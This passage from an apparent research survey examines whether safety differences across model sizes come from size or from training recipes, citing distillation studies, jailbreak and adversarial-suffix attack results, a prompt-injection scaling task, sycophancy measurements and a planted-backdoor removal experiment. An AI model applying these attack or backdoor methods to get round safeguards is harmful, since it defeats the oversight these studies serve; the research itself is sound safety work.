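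The record is also vague about which teacher model each student learned from. Yang and colleagues give the teacher as "Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B" without saying which was used for which student. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, name the 235B as the 8B's teacher. If the students had different teachers, the training recipe varies even among the small models.

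Later models with the Qwen3 name don't always use the same training recipe. *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a model for several kinds of input that reuses the two-phase distillation and the same pair of teachers. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on models that also process images and video, describes distillation on text alone, followed by reinforcement learning. We therefore can't assume that Alibaba trained a Qwen3-VL model the same way as the Qwen3 8B just because they are similar in size.

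### Llama 2-Chat and its missing 34B

Distillation within a model family predates Qwen3. Meta trained Llama 2 at 7B, 13B, 34B and 70B in 2023, and *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes the training in unusual detail. All four sizes were trained on two trillion tokens, but the 34B and 70B used half the learning rate of the smaller two. Meta's energy table also lists 350 watts per processor for the 34B and 400 for the others, which suggests that only the 34B was trained on the company's production cluster rather than its research cluster.

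The chat versions began with supervised fine-tuning and then went through several rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Meta used rejection sampling for most of these rounds. A model writes several answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the best one becomes a training example. Only the 70B model generated answers this way, and Meta trained the three smaller models on its highest-scoring answers. Touvron and colleagues left analysis of this distillation's effect for future work.

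The last step was a second form of reinforcement learning, which maximises

R = R̃ − β × D(π, π₀).

R̃ is the score from the reward models, and D measures how far the model π has moved from its starting point π₀. The constant β sets how strongly that movement is penalised. Meta used β = 0.01 for the 7B and 13B models and 0.005 for the 34B and 70B, so the penalty kept the smaller models closer to their earlier behaviour.

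Meta's published scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, do not rise steadily with model size. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative was 57.0% at 7B, 62.2% at 13B, 67.2% at 34B and 64.1% at 70B. The final drop amounts to 25 of the test's 817 questions (a total given in the appendix to *Llama 2*), or about 1.3 times its standard error if we treat the two sets of answers as independent. It is therefore weak evidence that the scores differ because the 70B was the teacher and the 34B a student. The rise from 7B to 34B is more than four times its standard error.

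Training at a fixed size changes this score at least as much. Fine-tuning raised the 70B model's score from 50.2% to 64.1%. *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models* (2023) reports 60.95% for another 70B chat model, 3.2 points below Meta's published 64.1%. That gap is slightly larger than the reversal between 34B and 70B.

Meta held back the 34B because of "a lack of time to sufficiently red team", meaning to have people attack the model in search of faults. The delay doesn't show that the 34B failed a test, and it had the best TruthfulQA score of the four sizes. The three sizes that Meta released score 57.0%, 62.2% and 64.1%, rising steadily with size. The reversal therefore depends on the 34B, which outsiders could not download and retest at the time.

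### DeepSeek, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3

Training differs most sharply within the DeepSeek-R1 series, on which the safety surveys disagreed most. According to Yamaguchi and colleagues, the distilled models were trained on about 800,000 samples from the 671B DeepSeek-R1, without reinforcement learning. Yamaguchi and colleagues found no record of safety-specific training for these models. R1 itself did have reinforcement learning, including a stage that used a safety reward model trained on 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe. Any safety trend that extends to the 671B model therefore compares models trained only to imitate R1 with one that DeepSeek trained directly for safety.

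Meta made the 1B and 3B sizes of Llama 3.2 by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, which removes part of the network, and then training the smaller networks to match the predictions of the 8B and 70B models. Because the smaller models started from the 8B's parameters instead of random ones, they may share some chance effects of its pretraining run.

Google describes the same kind of post-training for all four Gemma 3 sizes, but it gave the larger ones far more text in pretraining.

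| Models | Pretraining | Post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 30B-A3B | 36 trillion tokens | Distillation from the 32B or 235B-A22B |
| Qwen3 32B, 235B-A22B | 36 trillion tokens | Four stages, two of them reinforcement learning |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B, 8B | Base models from Alibaba and Meta | Fine-tuning on R1's samples |
| DeepSeek-R1 671B | DeepSeek's own base model | Reinforcement learning, including a safety reward |
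| Llama 3.2 1B, 3B | Pruning of Llama 3.1 8B, then distillation | Fine-tuning and preference optimisation |
| Gemma 3 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 2, 4, 12 and 14 trillion tokens respectively | Distillation and reinforcement learning at every size |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B, 13B | 2 trillion tokens | The 70B's best answers, then β = 0.01 |
| Llama 2-Chat 34B | 2 trillion tokens | The 70B's best answers, then β = 0.005 |
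| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 2 trillion tokens | Its own best answers, then β = 0.005 |

### The premise of aiXamine

*aiXamine* assumes that models in the same family share their post-training. According to these records, that is false for Qwen3 whenever a comparison crosses from 14B to 32B. For Qwen3.5, the study cites only the report on Qwen3, an earlier generation. Its Llama series combines three releases: 3.2 at 1B and 3B, 3.1 at 8B, and 3.3 at 70B. The assumption fits Gemma 3 best, although the 27B model was pretrained on seven times as much text as the 1B.

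The Qwen3.5 scores themselves give some reason for doubt. Each is out of 100, and higher is better.

| Qwen3.5 size | Jailbreak resistance | Safety alignment | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 54.5 | 94.8 | 65.9 |
| 2B | 62.8 | 96.3 | 59.5 |
| 4B | 98.6 | 85.2 | 51.0 |
| 9B | 98.8 | 86.6 | 52.7 |
| 27B | 99.5 | 85.6 | 48.4 |

Between 2B and 4B, jailbreak resistance rises by 36 points and safety alignment falls by 11. Between 4B and 27B, neither score changes by more than 1.5 points, even though size increases nearly sevenfold. *aiXamine* suggests that scores generally level off near 4B because models need a minimum size to learn complex safety behaviour. That could explain the rise in jailbreak resistance, but not the fall in safety alignment. A different training recipe below 4B, or a different default setting for written reasoning, could explain both. This remains a conjecture without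 a training record for each size, but the scores support it at least as well as they support a size threshold.

### Whether such differences can change safety

An older experiment suggests that a difference in training recipe can easily move safety scores by as much as the gaps between sizes in one family. *How Far Can Camels Go?*, a 2023 comparison of instruction datasets, reports results for Meta's original LLaMA at 7B and 13B, with both sizes fine-tuned on the same 14 datasets or mixtures. After training on Open Assistant, the 7B produced toxic text in 39.2% of its outputs and the 13B in 5.2%. After training on Unnatural Instructions, the figures were 35.8% and 55.7%. The larger model was less toxic with nine of the 14 and more toxic with five, so which size looked better depended on the choice of data.

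The most striking figure on distillation comes from *aiXamine*, which scores Llama 3.1 8B at 56.9 for "adversarial robustness" and DeepSeek's distilled version of the same model at 2.6. It attributes the drop to DeepSeek's use of only off-policy distillation, in which the student copies a teacher's exact wording and is never corrected on its own output. According to the paper, this makes the student overconfident in a narrow set of continuations, so a small change to the input can change its answer. As evidence, it compares the models' internal states on 50 altered prompts. The distilled Llama's states had almost nothing in common with the original's (a cosine similarity of 0.09, where 1 means the same direction), while those of a version distilled by a method with on-policy correction stayed close to the original's, at 0.83.

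The collapse is hard to interpret, however. The test consists of classification tasks with altered wording, such as deciding whether a review is positive, and doesn't measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. Random guessing would get at least a third of such questions right, so a score of 2.6 suggests that the distilled model usually failed to give a usable label, perhaps because its reasoning ran past the limit of 2,048 tokens. DeepSeek's distilled version of Qwen3 8B scored 65.6 on the same test, which counts against both explanations. The distilled Llama's safety scores fell less steeply, from 96.6 to 73.4 on safety alignment and from 55.4 to 43.9 on jailbreak resistance. Those are still large differences for two models of the same size and origin.

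Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. They took three small assistants that already refused most harmful requests and distilled each from a larger model by the same developer, using about 15,000 harmless instructions. One version of the training text included the chat template, the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's, and the other was plain text. For comparison, they also fine-tuned each small assistant on the same data without the larger model. The percentages below are attack success rates, measured with each benchmark's own judge of harmful answers.

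| Student and test | Before | Distilled, plain text | Distilled, chat template | Fine-tuned only, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% | 22.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% | 53.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% | 41.7% |
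| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% | 31.9% |

Harmful answers became more common in every row when the training used the chat template, by up to 35 points. But the last column shows that the teacher often wasn't the cause. Gemma on SORRY-Bench and Qwen on both tests gave about as many harmful answers after ordinary fine-tuning on the same harmless data. The teacher made the results clearly worse only for Llama and Gemma on HarmBench.

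Budathoki and colleagues then gave the template to only one of the two models during distillation. The harm seems to come from giving it to both. Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench was 18.3% when only the student had the template, 16.9% when only the teacher had it, and 51.4% when both did. Llama had the same pattern on HarmBench. Budathoki and colleagues conclude instead that the student's format is the main cause of the damage, but that explanation fits their figures less well.

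The student models in this experiment were already finished assistants, whereas DeepSeek and Alibaba distilled their models earlier in training and on far more data, so the effect may differ in size there. The experiment still shows that a formatting choice too small to appear in most lists of training stages can shift harmful compliance by tens of points.

Distillation can also make a model safer. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, used a teacher whose pretraining text already contained rewritten safe documents and refusals. The student, an ordinary 1.7B base model, wrote answers to safety prompts, and at each position training reduced the divergence

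D = Σ p(v) log[p(v) / q(v)],

where p(v) is the student's probability for the next token v and q(v) the teacher's. The divergence is zero when the two agree. The student then had the same safety post-training as a control model that had skipped the distillation. When the researchers later fine-tuned both on school mathematics, the average attack success rate over four benchmarks rose by 5.00 points for the distilled student and 11.58 for the control. Shang and colleagues also report that on-policy distillation passed on this resistance better than off-policy distillation did. That makes the contrast between Qwen3's small models, which had both kinds, and DeepSeek's, which had only the off-policy kind, more than a technicality.

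A safe teacher does not guarantee a safe student. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) paired seven reasoning models as teachers with six students from 0.5B to 14B. Each teacher was given written safety rules and a prompt, and produced its reasoning and an answer. A guard model filtered out poor examples, and the students trained on the rest without seeing the rules. Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers, but on three collections of harmful and jailbreak prompts, attack success rates against the students did not follow the size or safety of the teacher. This mismatch persisted after reinforcement learning. An earlier study by other researchers had found that the gap between teacher and student grew with the difference in size.

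When a student gave an unsafe answer, its internal state was closer to that of its base model, the model before this training, than when it gave a safe one. Pathmanathan and Huang infer that unsafe habits survive from the base model. If so, models of different sizes that share a teacher can still differ in safety because their base models differ. The study used the same guard model to filter the training examples and judge the results, which probably inflates every student's safety score somewhat.

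### The case for comparing siblings anyway

Comparing sizes within a family is defensible because the models usually share far more than models from different developers do, including most of their pretraining text and often a teacher model. Distillation is also meant to make the small model behave like the large one, so a small model trained without reinforcement learning may still acquire much of what the teacher gained from it.

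Yamaguchi and colleagues found some evidence of such inheritance. They took opening sentences from the reasoning that DeepSeek's distilled Llama 8B wrote in response to a request about identity theft. They had that model and the distilled Qwen 7B continue from each sentence 15 times, and scored compliance from 0 to 1. Scores averaged 0.98 for Llama and 1.00 for Qwen after an opening that treated the crime as a puzzle for the model to work out, and 0.00 and 0.13 after one that noted that someone else was asking. The match was looser for another opening, at 0.18 and 0.58. The two students' base models come from different companies, so their common teacher is a plausible source of the similarity.

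The defence works best for a restricted comparison. The five dense Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B have the same documented pretraining and form of distillation, so differences among them are better evidence about the effect of size than a comparison that includes the 32B model. The defence also works for a buyer, who has to choose between finished models and need not care why one is safer. It is weaker as a general reason to attribute differences in a family's scores to size, because details of training can change refusals a lot while leaving a model's usefulness largely intact.

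### What a training record leaves open

A documented difference in recipe may not have caused a reversal. In Qwen3, the known change in recipe falls between 14B and 32B, but the two largest jumps in the two-document ranker test fall between 0.6B and 1.7B and between 8B and 14B, so the difference Alibaba disclosed cannot explain them. They might instead come from size, a change of teacher partway down the family, or an accident of one training run.

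In Gemma 3, the documented training differences match the safety scores more closely, but this doesn't show that the extra pretraining text caused more unsafe answers. Google trained the 12B model on three times as much text as the 4B, and the 12B's rate of unsafe answers in SSP-Bench was nearly double the 4B's. But the 12B also has three times as many parameters, and four models are too few to separate the effect of text from that of size. Nothing in the training record connects the extra text to harmful answers.

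A list of stages also omits details that could matter, such as how many safety examples each size trained on, whether the developer changed the final part of pretraining for one model, and how many candidates the team trained before picking one to release. Two sizes with the same entry in the table above may therefore have been trained differently.

The Qwen team trained two versions of its 8B model from the same checkpoint, one with reinforcement learning and one with on-policy distillation. Testing both on harmful requests could have helped isolate the effect of training method on safety, but the published comparison covers only mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

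## Experiments that change size and keep the training recipe

Researchers who run the training themselves can keep the recipe the same at every size. They usually take base models of several sizes pretrained on the same text, fine-tune each one in the same way, and run the same tests on all of them. They can also do the pretraining themselves, which is more expensive but lets them include safety data at that stage too. In either case, a gap in safety behaviour between two sizes cannot come from distillation or an extra safety dataset used at only one of them, as it could in Qwen3 or the DeepSeek-R1 series.

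The early experiments of this kind, from 2022, covered few model sizes. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli and colleagues compared three sizes, from 2.7B to 52B parameters. Larger models were harder to attack only if they had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) describe the link it found between size and resistance as weak, and note that a clear trend is hard to identify from three sizes. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues had an invented user state an opinion before asking a question, and found that larger models agreed with the user more often. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, dates from the same period.

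### Pythia and Qwen2.5 under attack

Howe and colleagues used many more sizes. Their main family was Pythia, ten base models built for research and all pretrained the same way on about 300 billion tokens of public text. They replaced each model's output layer, which normally predicts the next token, with one that chooses between two labels. The resulting classifiers had from 7.6M to 11.6B parameters. They did the same with Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 14B.

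Each classifier made three passes over 20,000 examples of its task, with the same learning rate at every size, and the team repeated this fine-tuning with at least three seeds. There were six tasks:

- deciding whether an email is spam (Spam)
- deciding whether a film review is positive (IMDB)
- choosing the more helpful of two conversations with an assistant (Helpful)
- choosing the more harmless of two such conversations (Harmless)
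- checking whether two passwords match (PasswordMatch)
- comparing the lengths of two words (WordLength)

The attacks added a short string of tokens to the end of the input, either chosen at random or found by an automatic search for a string that changes the answer. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified examples that the string turns into errors. Counting only these examples avoids mistaking poor ability for vulnerability to attack, which matters when the largest model is about 1,500 times the size of the smallest. This safeguard works less well on the hardest tasks. On Helpful, the smallest and largest Pythia models both had accuracies as low as 60.9%, where guessing would give about 50%, so many of their correct answers were probably lucky and easy to overturn.

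Size had a different effect on each task. On IMDB, the median success rate of the strongest attack fell from almost 100% against the smallest Pythia model to under 20% against the largest. On Spam, the rate was higher at 6.7B than at 123.7M. On WordLength, size made no visible difference. The other two attack methods gave similar results for Pythia. The team set attack strength separately for each task to keep the rates away from 0% and 100%, so only the direction of the change with size can be compared between tasks, not the rates themselves.

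The Qwen2.5 results were no more consistent. Larger models were somewhat more resistant on IMDB and Harmless, but not on Spam and not clearly on Helpful. The sizes also differed less than in Pythia. Howe and colleagues attribute this partly to the narrower range of sizes, and suspect that Qwen2.5's enormous pretraining corpus, much of it written by larger models, also contributed.

In the Pythia experiments, every size had the same pretraining text and the same fine-tuning, but size still helped on one task and not on another. A reversal or other irregular trend in a released family is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the developer trained one size differently.

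### Why safety training makes the trend clearer

The seventh task showed a much clearer trend, with attack success falling at every increase in size. The team put harmful questions from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, to the finished Qwen2.5 assistants, and GPT-4o judged whether each model had answered. The attack success rate counted only questions that the model had refused before the attack. Those refusal rates were as low as 55.6% at 0.5B, compared with 98.1% at 14B, so the sizes were scored on different sets of questions. The smallest model was scored only on questions it was already inclined to refuse, which should have lowered its attack success rate, but its rate was still the highest.

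Howe and colleagues think the trend is clean because these assistants had gone through safety training, while the classifiers had not. The assistants' training recipes may also differ between sizes, so this comparison alone cannot confirm the explanation. A better test is adversarial training, in which a model learns from examples that an attacker has altered. In each round, the team attacked 200 more training examples, added them to a pool, and trained the classifier on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from unaltered data. On several tasks, attack success fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. Further rounds brought it below 5% for every size.

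Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of resistance. On Spam, where size had not reliably helped before, the larger Pythia classifiers became harder to attack after training that used 0.001% as much compute as pretraining.

A likely reason is that ordinary fine-tuning corrects mistakes on normal emails but does not train the model's response to an added string. Resistance is then a by-product, which can increase or decrease with size depending on the task. Adversarial training trains resistance directly, and larger models usually learn from fewer examples. The red-teaming result of Ganguli and colleagues fits this account, because size helped only the models trained on human preferences. One complication is that where large classifiers started with an advantage, they kept it during adversarial training but did not extend it.

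The benefit of size also depended on how closely the attack used in training resembled the one used in testing. After training on strings at the end of the input, larger models kept most of their protection when the string appeared 90% of the way through, while smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. No size was reliably protected against a string at the beginning. Training on random strings helped the small models much more than the larger ones. It cut the success rate of the stronger, search-based attack on the small models from above 95% to below 75%.

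A model family could therefore show a smooth trend on attacks that resemble its safety data and an irregular one on other attacks. This would fit the irregular results of the ranker experiments, provided developers had not trained their models to ignore text planted in search results.

### The cost of correcting each size

Canale measures how much training a model needs to reach a fixed safety target, instead of how safe it is after fixed training. He models this cost, which he calls the alignment burden, as

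B(N) = a × N^α,

where N is the number of parameters. The exponent α describes how fast the cost grows with size. With α = 0.48, for example, a model ten times larger needs about three times as much compute to correct. If α is below 1, the cost grows more slowly than the model does, and correction takes a shrinking share of a budget proportional to size.

He first applied this to Howe and colleagues' published data on eight Pythia sizes up to 2.6B. The compute needed to reduce attack success on Spam to 10% grew as N^0.60 (95% interval for the exponent: 0.42 to 0.78). The exponent for WordLength was 0.49, although size had made no difference on that task before adversarial training.

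In these data, however, the recipe also varied across sizes. To spend similar compute on every size, the original team gave the smallest model 60 rounds of adversarial training and the largest of the eight only five. The four smallest models received the same number of rounds, but the interval for them alone, −0.37 to 0.87, is too wide to show whether the cost rises with size.

Canale then ran his own experiment, applying one corrective recipe to all seven Qwen2.5 base models from 0.5B to 72B. Before starting, he publicly registered the protocol, the analysis code and the rule for classifying each exponent, which made it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. At each size, he froze the original parameters and trained a small set of added ones, called an adapter.

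All the test questions offered two answers. Some, from the question sets of Perez and colleagues, checked whether the model agreed with an invented user. Others came from TruthfulQA, and a third group asked about dispositions, such as whether the model would accept power over a small country. The measure for each run was the number of training examples needed for the failure rate to meet the target and still meet it at the next check. The model's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also had to stay within two points of its starting value.

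| Failure | Rate before correction, 0.5B to 72B | Target | Exponent, counted in examples | Exponent, counted in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the user's stated view | Rises from 61% to 96% | 55% | −0.11 | 0.89 (0.52 to 1.27) |
| Choosing a false answer | Falls from 53% to 12% | 10% | −1.05 | −0.05 (−0.58 to 0.33) |
| Choosing a risky disposition | Stays between 37% and 48% | 5% | −0.52 | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) |

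The intervals account for the study's multiple comparisons. The two exponents in each row differ by exactly one because the compute needed per example is proportional to the model's size. For risky dispositions, correcting a larger model therefore takes fewer examples but more compute. Both measures are valid, so a claim that safety training becomes easier with size has to specify whether it counts examples or compute.

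The result for false answers is weaker than it looks, because much of the larger models' advantage came from starting closer to the target. The 72B model started at 12%, only two percentage points above the target, so it needed little correction. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's starting rate, the compute exponent rose from 0.09 (for the original target, measured in the same way) to 0.57.

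Before correction, sycophancy rose with model size, as Perez and colleagues had also found, but the increase was mostly on political questions. The test is also narrower than it looks, because its 2,000 items come from only 55 underlying questions.

The study's clearest chance result came from correcting sycophancy. The 14B and 32B models reached the target after a few hundred examples at most, but the 72B model needed between 2,048 and 4,096. This apparent sharp reversal rested on one run, because the budget had allowed three seeds at the smaller sizes and only one at 72B. Canale later added two more seeds at 72B, and both runs reached the target after 128 to 256 examples. The base model, recipe and test questions were the same each time, so the apparent jump came from the seed of one short fine-tuning run.

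Another irregular result has had no such check. Canale planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger, in the finished Qwen2.5 assistants at five sizes from 0.5B to 14B, then gave them safety training. When that training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at every size, but without the trigger, 4,096 examples removed it only at 3B. There was only one run per size, as there had been for sycophancy at 72B, so the success at 3B may not be a real peculiarity of that model, though it looks like one.

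### Which risks grow with size

Not all the earlier findings that Canale collected meet the standard of a constant recipe. The table sorts them by risk.

| Risk | Findings that it grows with size | Findings that it shrinks | Flat or mixed findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Prompts full of harmful examples need fewer of them | Adversarial training needs fewer examples | No relation within families from 7B to 70B |
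| Poisoned training data | Models from 1.5B to 72B become more susceptible | – | – |
| Sycophancy | Larger models agree with users more | – | Common across assistants |
| False or overconfident answers | The largest pretrained models were the least truthful | Larger models judge their own certainty better | Accuracy improves but honesty does not |
| Deception and backdoors | Planted backdoors survive safety training best in the largest models | With a lie detector in training, undetected deception falls from 34% at 1B to 14% at 405B | – |
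| Exploiting a flawed reward | More capable agents do it more often | A 6.9B model over-optimises less than a 1B model | Little dependence on the size of the model in training |

Several entries in the second column describe abilities as much as faults. For instance, a model that learns a harmful pattern from fewer examples in its prompt also learns from prompts more efficiently. Such a risk could grow steadily with size even if the developer gave every model in the family equally thorough safety training.

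The row on false answers shows how much a trend can depend on which models are compared. The original TruthfulQA study of 2021 found that the largest models were the least truthful, but on questions from the same benchmark, the Qwen2.5 base models improved greatly with size. The two-choice format may account for part of the difference. The questions may also have appeared in the newer models' pretraining text, and larger models tend to memorize more of that text. Canale did not check for this.

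### Safety data in pretraining

Two projects from 2026 trained their own models from scratch, so they also controlled the pretraining. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) inserted a short verdict after every few sentences of the pretraining text, stating whether the passage was safe. The model learned to produce these verdicts on its own writing and to stop after an unsafe one. The team compared three recipes at 135M, 360M, 1.7B and 4B parameters: no verdicts, verdicts only in post-training, and verdicts throughout.

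The full method had the lowest attack success rate at all four sizes. The order of the recipes did not depend on size, which is useful to a developer who wants to try out a method on small models. At 1.7B, the team tested harmful requests for which an attacker had already written the opening of the answer. Models trained with no verdicts gave unsafe answers to 64.2% of these requests, compared with 17.7% for models with verdicts only in post-training and 7.5% for models with verdicts throughout.

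Li and colleagues also measured how well the models recognised unsafe text. On this measure, the full method's benefit shrank as the models grew, because models given verdicts only in post-training improved quickly with size. The researchers suggest that larger models can learn the distinction from fewer examples, which agrees with the adversarial-training results.

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026), the benefit of early safety data moved in the other direction. The researchers added short first-person reflections to about a tenth of the pretraining documents, each judging the text by a written set of values. One version was trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, and another only in the last stage. Both then received the same post-training.

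The comparison covered a 1.7B model trained on 100 billion tokens and a 3B model trained on 500 billion. In moral dilemmas with a risky option, early reflections reduced risky choices by about 4 percentage points more than late ones did in the smaller experiment and by 19 points more in the larger. On a hard test of whether the model followed the written values, the advantage of starting early grew from about 7 to 14 points. For jailbreak resistance, however, late reflections worked as well as early ones or slightly better in both experiments.

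The larger model had 1.8 times as many parameters but was trained on five times as much text, so the difference between the two experiments can't be attributed to size alone. Minder and colleagues describe the advantage as growing with the pretraining budget, which is the most that two data points can support. Training a 1.7B model on 500 billion tokens would have helped separate the effects of size and data. The result still shows that small experiments can mislead, because anyone who had seen only the 1.7B models would have concluded that timing hardly matters for the moral dilemmas.

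### What "the same recipe" means

Any choice of how much text to train each size on affects which effect of size an experiment measures. All the Pythia models were trained on the same 300 billion tokens, which is about 21,000 tokens per parameter for the 14M model and 25 for the 12B. This design shows what happens when a developer adds parameters but keeps the corpus fixed. Keeping the ratio of text to parameters constant would better imitate a developer with a larger budget, and the effect of size could go in the opposite direction.

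Learning rates raise a similar difficulty, because an update that one size tolerates may damage another. Canale used the same rate throughout, and the smallest Qwen2.5 model lost general knowledge as he corrected its behaviour. Only one of its six runs on false answers and risky dispositions met the target without losing more general knowledge than permitted.

This affected his conclusions when he repeated the experiment on five Qwen3 base models. The exponent for risky dispositions was 0.30, well below 1, but the smallest model (0.6B) had again lost too much knowledge to reach the target. Without that model the exponent was 0.85, with an interval of 0.52 to 1.20, so the finding that correction takes relatively less effort as size increases depended on a model that the recipe did not suit. A lower learning rate might have removed the problem, but the 0.6B model would then have had a different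 recipe from the others.

Developers usually accept such differences, as Meta did for Llama 2 and Alibaba for Qwen3. An experiment with identical settings therefore isolates the effect of size better, but is less representative of how developers train model families.

Even the same setting can have different effects at different sizes. The adapter in the Qwen2.5 experiment had the same rank, a measure of its complexity, at every size, but it amounted to just under 2% of the parameters at 0.5B and 0.3% at 72B. Li and colleagues' models have 30, 32, 24 and 36 layers, from smallest to largest, so the 1.7B model is shallower than the 135M. If a safety score dipped at 1.7B, depth would be as good an explanation as the number of parameters.

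One solution is to run the experiment twice, once with identical settings and once with settings tuned for each size using a measure other than safety, such as how well the model predicts text. A bend that appears in both versions is unlikely to come from a recipe that happened to suit one size. Running both versions roughly doubles the cost, and none of the four projects did it.

### Small models and single pretraining runs

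Most of these models are far smaller than the assistants people use. The two projects that did their own pretraining stopped at 4B and 3B parameters, and Howe and colleagues adversarially trained models of up to 11.6B. Canale reached 72B by training only adapters on Alibaba's pretrained Qwen2.5 models, which differ in pretraining settings as well as in size.

Small models also limit what an experimenter can measure. Among the Qwen2.5 assistants, only those with at least 3B parameters refused more than 90% of harmful questions before any attack. Howe and colleagues therefore relied mainly on classification, where even a 7.6M model can do well on easy tasks. Their results apply most directly to content filters and guard models. It is less certain whether an assistant's refusals follow the same trends, since StrongREJECT was their only test of refusals.

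The most serious gap is that none of the four projects reports a second pretraining run at the same size with the same recipe. The Pythia experiment repeats fine-tuning with different seeds, but every classifier of a given size starts from the same base model. If pretraining had happened to make the 6.7B model unusually weak on spam, all its classifiers would have inherited the weakness, and their close agreement would have made it look like an effect of size. This is a realistic possibility, since Chang and colleagues attributed about a third of the variation among their 1B models to the pretraining run. The rise in attack success on Spam between 123.7M and 6.7B cannot come from a difference in pretraining text or fine-tuning, but it could still come from either model size or chance differences between pretraining runs.

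## Inverse and U-shaped scaling

A single bend in a model family's safety scores could come from two opposing tendencies that strengthen at different rates as models get larger. The idea came from a search for ordinary tasks on which larger models do worse.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. The organisers received 99 submissions over two rounds and gave third prizes to eleven. They awarded no second or grand prize, mainly because the entries did not show convincingly that failure would matter in practice.

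The organisers tested the entries on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. Entrants had no access to some of these models, so they could not tailor a task to the quirks of every series. Contractors answered a sample of each task and agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time. This check mattered because larger models would also score worse on an easy task whose official answers were wrong.

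McKenzie and colleagues proposed four causes for the results.

| Proposed cause | Winning tasks | Example of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Strong prior: memorised text outweighs the prompt | Resisting Correction, Memo Trap, Redefine, Prompt Injection | Told to end the saying about absence and the heart with "heavy", the model ends it with "fonder" |
| Unwanted imitation of human errors | Modus Tollens | Told that John has a dog if he has any pet, and that he has no dog, the model rejects the conclusion that he has no pet |
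| Distractor task: an easier task resembles the real one | Pattern Match Suppression, NeQA, Sig Figs, Into the Unknown | Asked whether a beagle is *not* a type of dog or *not* a type of pigeon, the model picks the dog |
| Misleading examples in the prompt | Hindsight Neglect, Repetitive Algebra | After examples in which good bets win and bad bets lose, the model approves of a bad bet that happened to win |

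They inferred these causes from the tasks and the trends, without an experiment that isolates any of them. The evidence for imitation is particularly weak. The correct answer to all 1,236 Modus Tollens questions is "yes", and most models scored close to 100% or 0%, so a larger model that defaulted to "no" would get the same score as one that had learned a human fallacy.

"Larger" in this contest means trained with more compute, which can come from more parameters or more text, so even a clean trend in these results is not purely an effect of model size. Fine-tuning did not reliably help. In the Resisting Correction task, the model has to repeat a sentence without fixing its typing error, and performance fell more steeply with scale in two series that OpenAI and Anthropic had fine-tuned on human judgements.

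Prompt Injection is the prize task closest to a safety test. The prompt tells the model to repeat or capitalise each sentence and to ignore any instructions inside the sentences. The last sentence contains an instruction. The smallest models did badly because they could not do the copying. Results improved up to roughly 10²¹ training operations, then got worse as models became able to follow the planted instruction. This is inverted-U scaling. A developer who tested only small models would have expected further improvement.

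McKenzie and colleagues thought susceptibility to injection would probably keep growing unless developers trained models to separate instructions from other input. Attack success rose almost steadily with Qwen3 model size in the four-document ranker test, which fits that expectation, but the results of the two-document test do not.

### A second turn in the larger PaLM models

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested the eleven tasks on Google's PaLM models at 1B, 8B, 62B and 540B parameters. The largest used nearly five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. Accuracy still fell with size on only four tasks: Redefine, Prompt Injection, Pattern Match Suppression and Into the Unknown. It improved throughout on Repetitive Algebra. On the other six tasks it followed a U shape, falling and then recovering.

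Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains a true task and a distractor. The beagle question shows how this would work. A small model cannot handle the multiple-choice format and guesses, so it is right about half the time. A medium-sized model knows that a beagle is a dog but misses the "not", so it is confidently wrong. A large model notices the "not" and answers correctly. Knowledge and reading both improve with size, but accuracy falls at medium size because models gain the knowledge first. Wei and colleagues call this account speculative and did not test it.

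The term "U-shaped" also covers some weak recoveries. McKenzie and colleagues report that the 540B PaLM model was still less accurate than the smallest PaLM model on Resisting Correction, Memo Trap, NeQA and Modus Tollens. They describe a strong recovery only for Hindsight Neglect and Sig Figs.

The 1B model trained on less text than the larger models. It used only 40 billion tokens, while the compute listed for the 540B model implies about 780 billion. Part of any decline after 1B could therefore come from the additional text rather than the increase in size.

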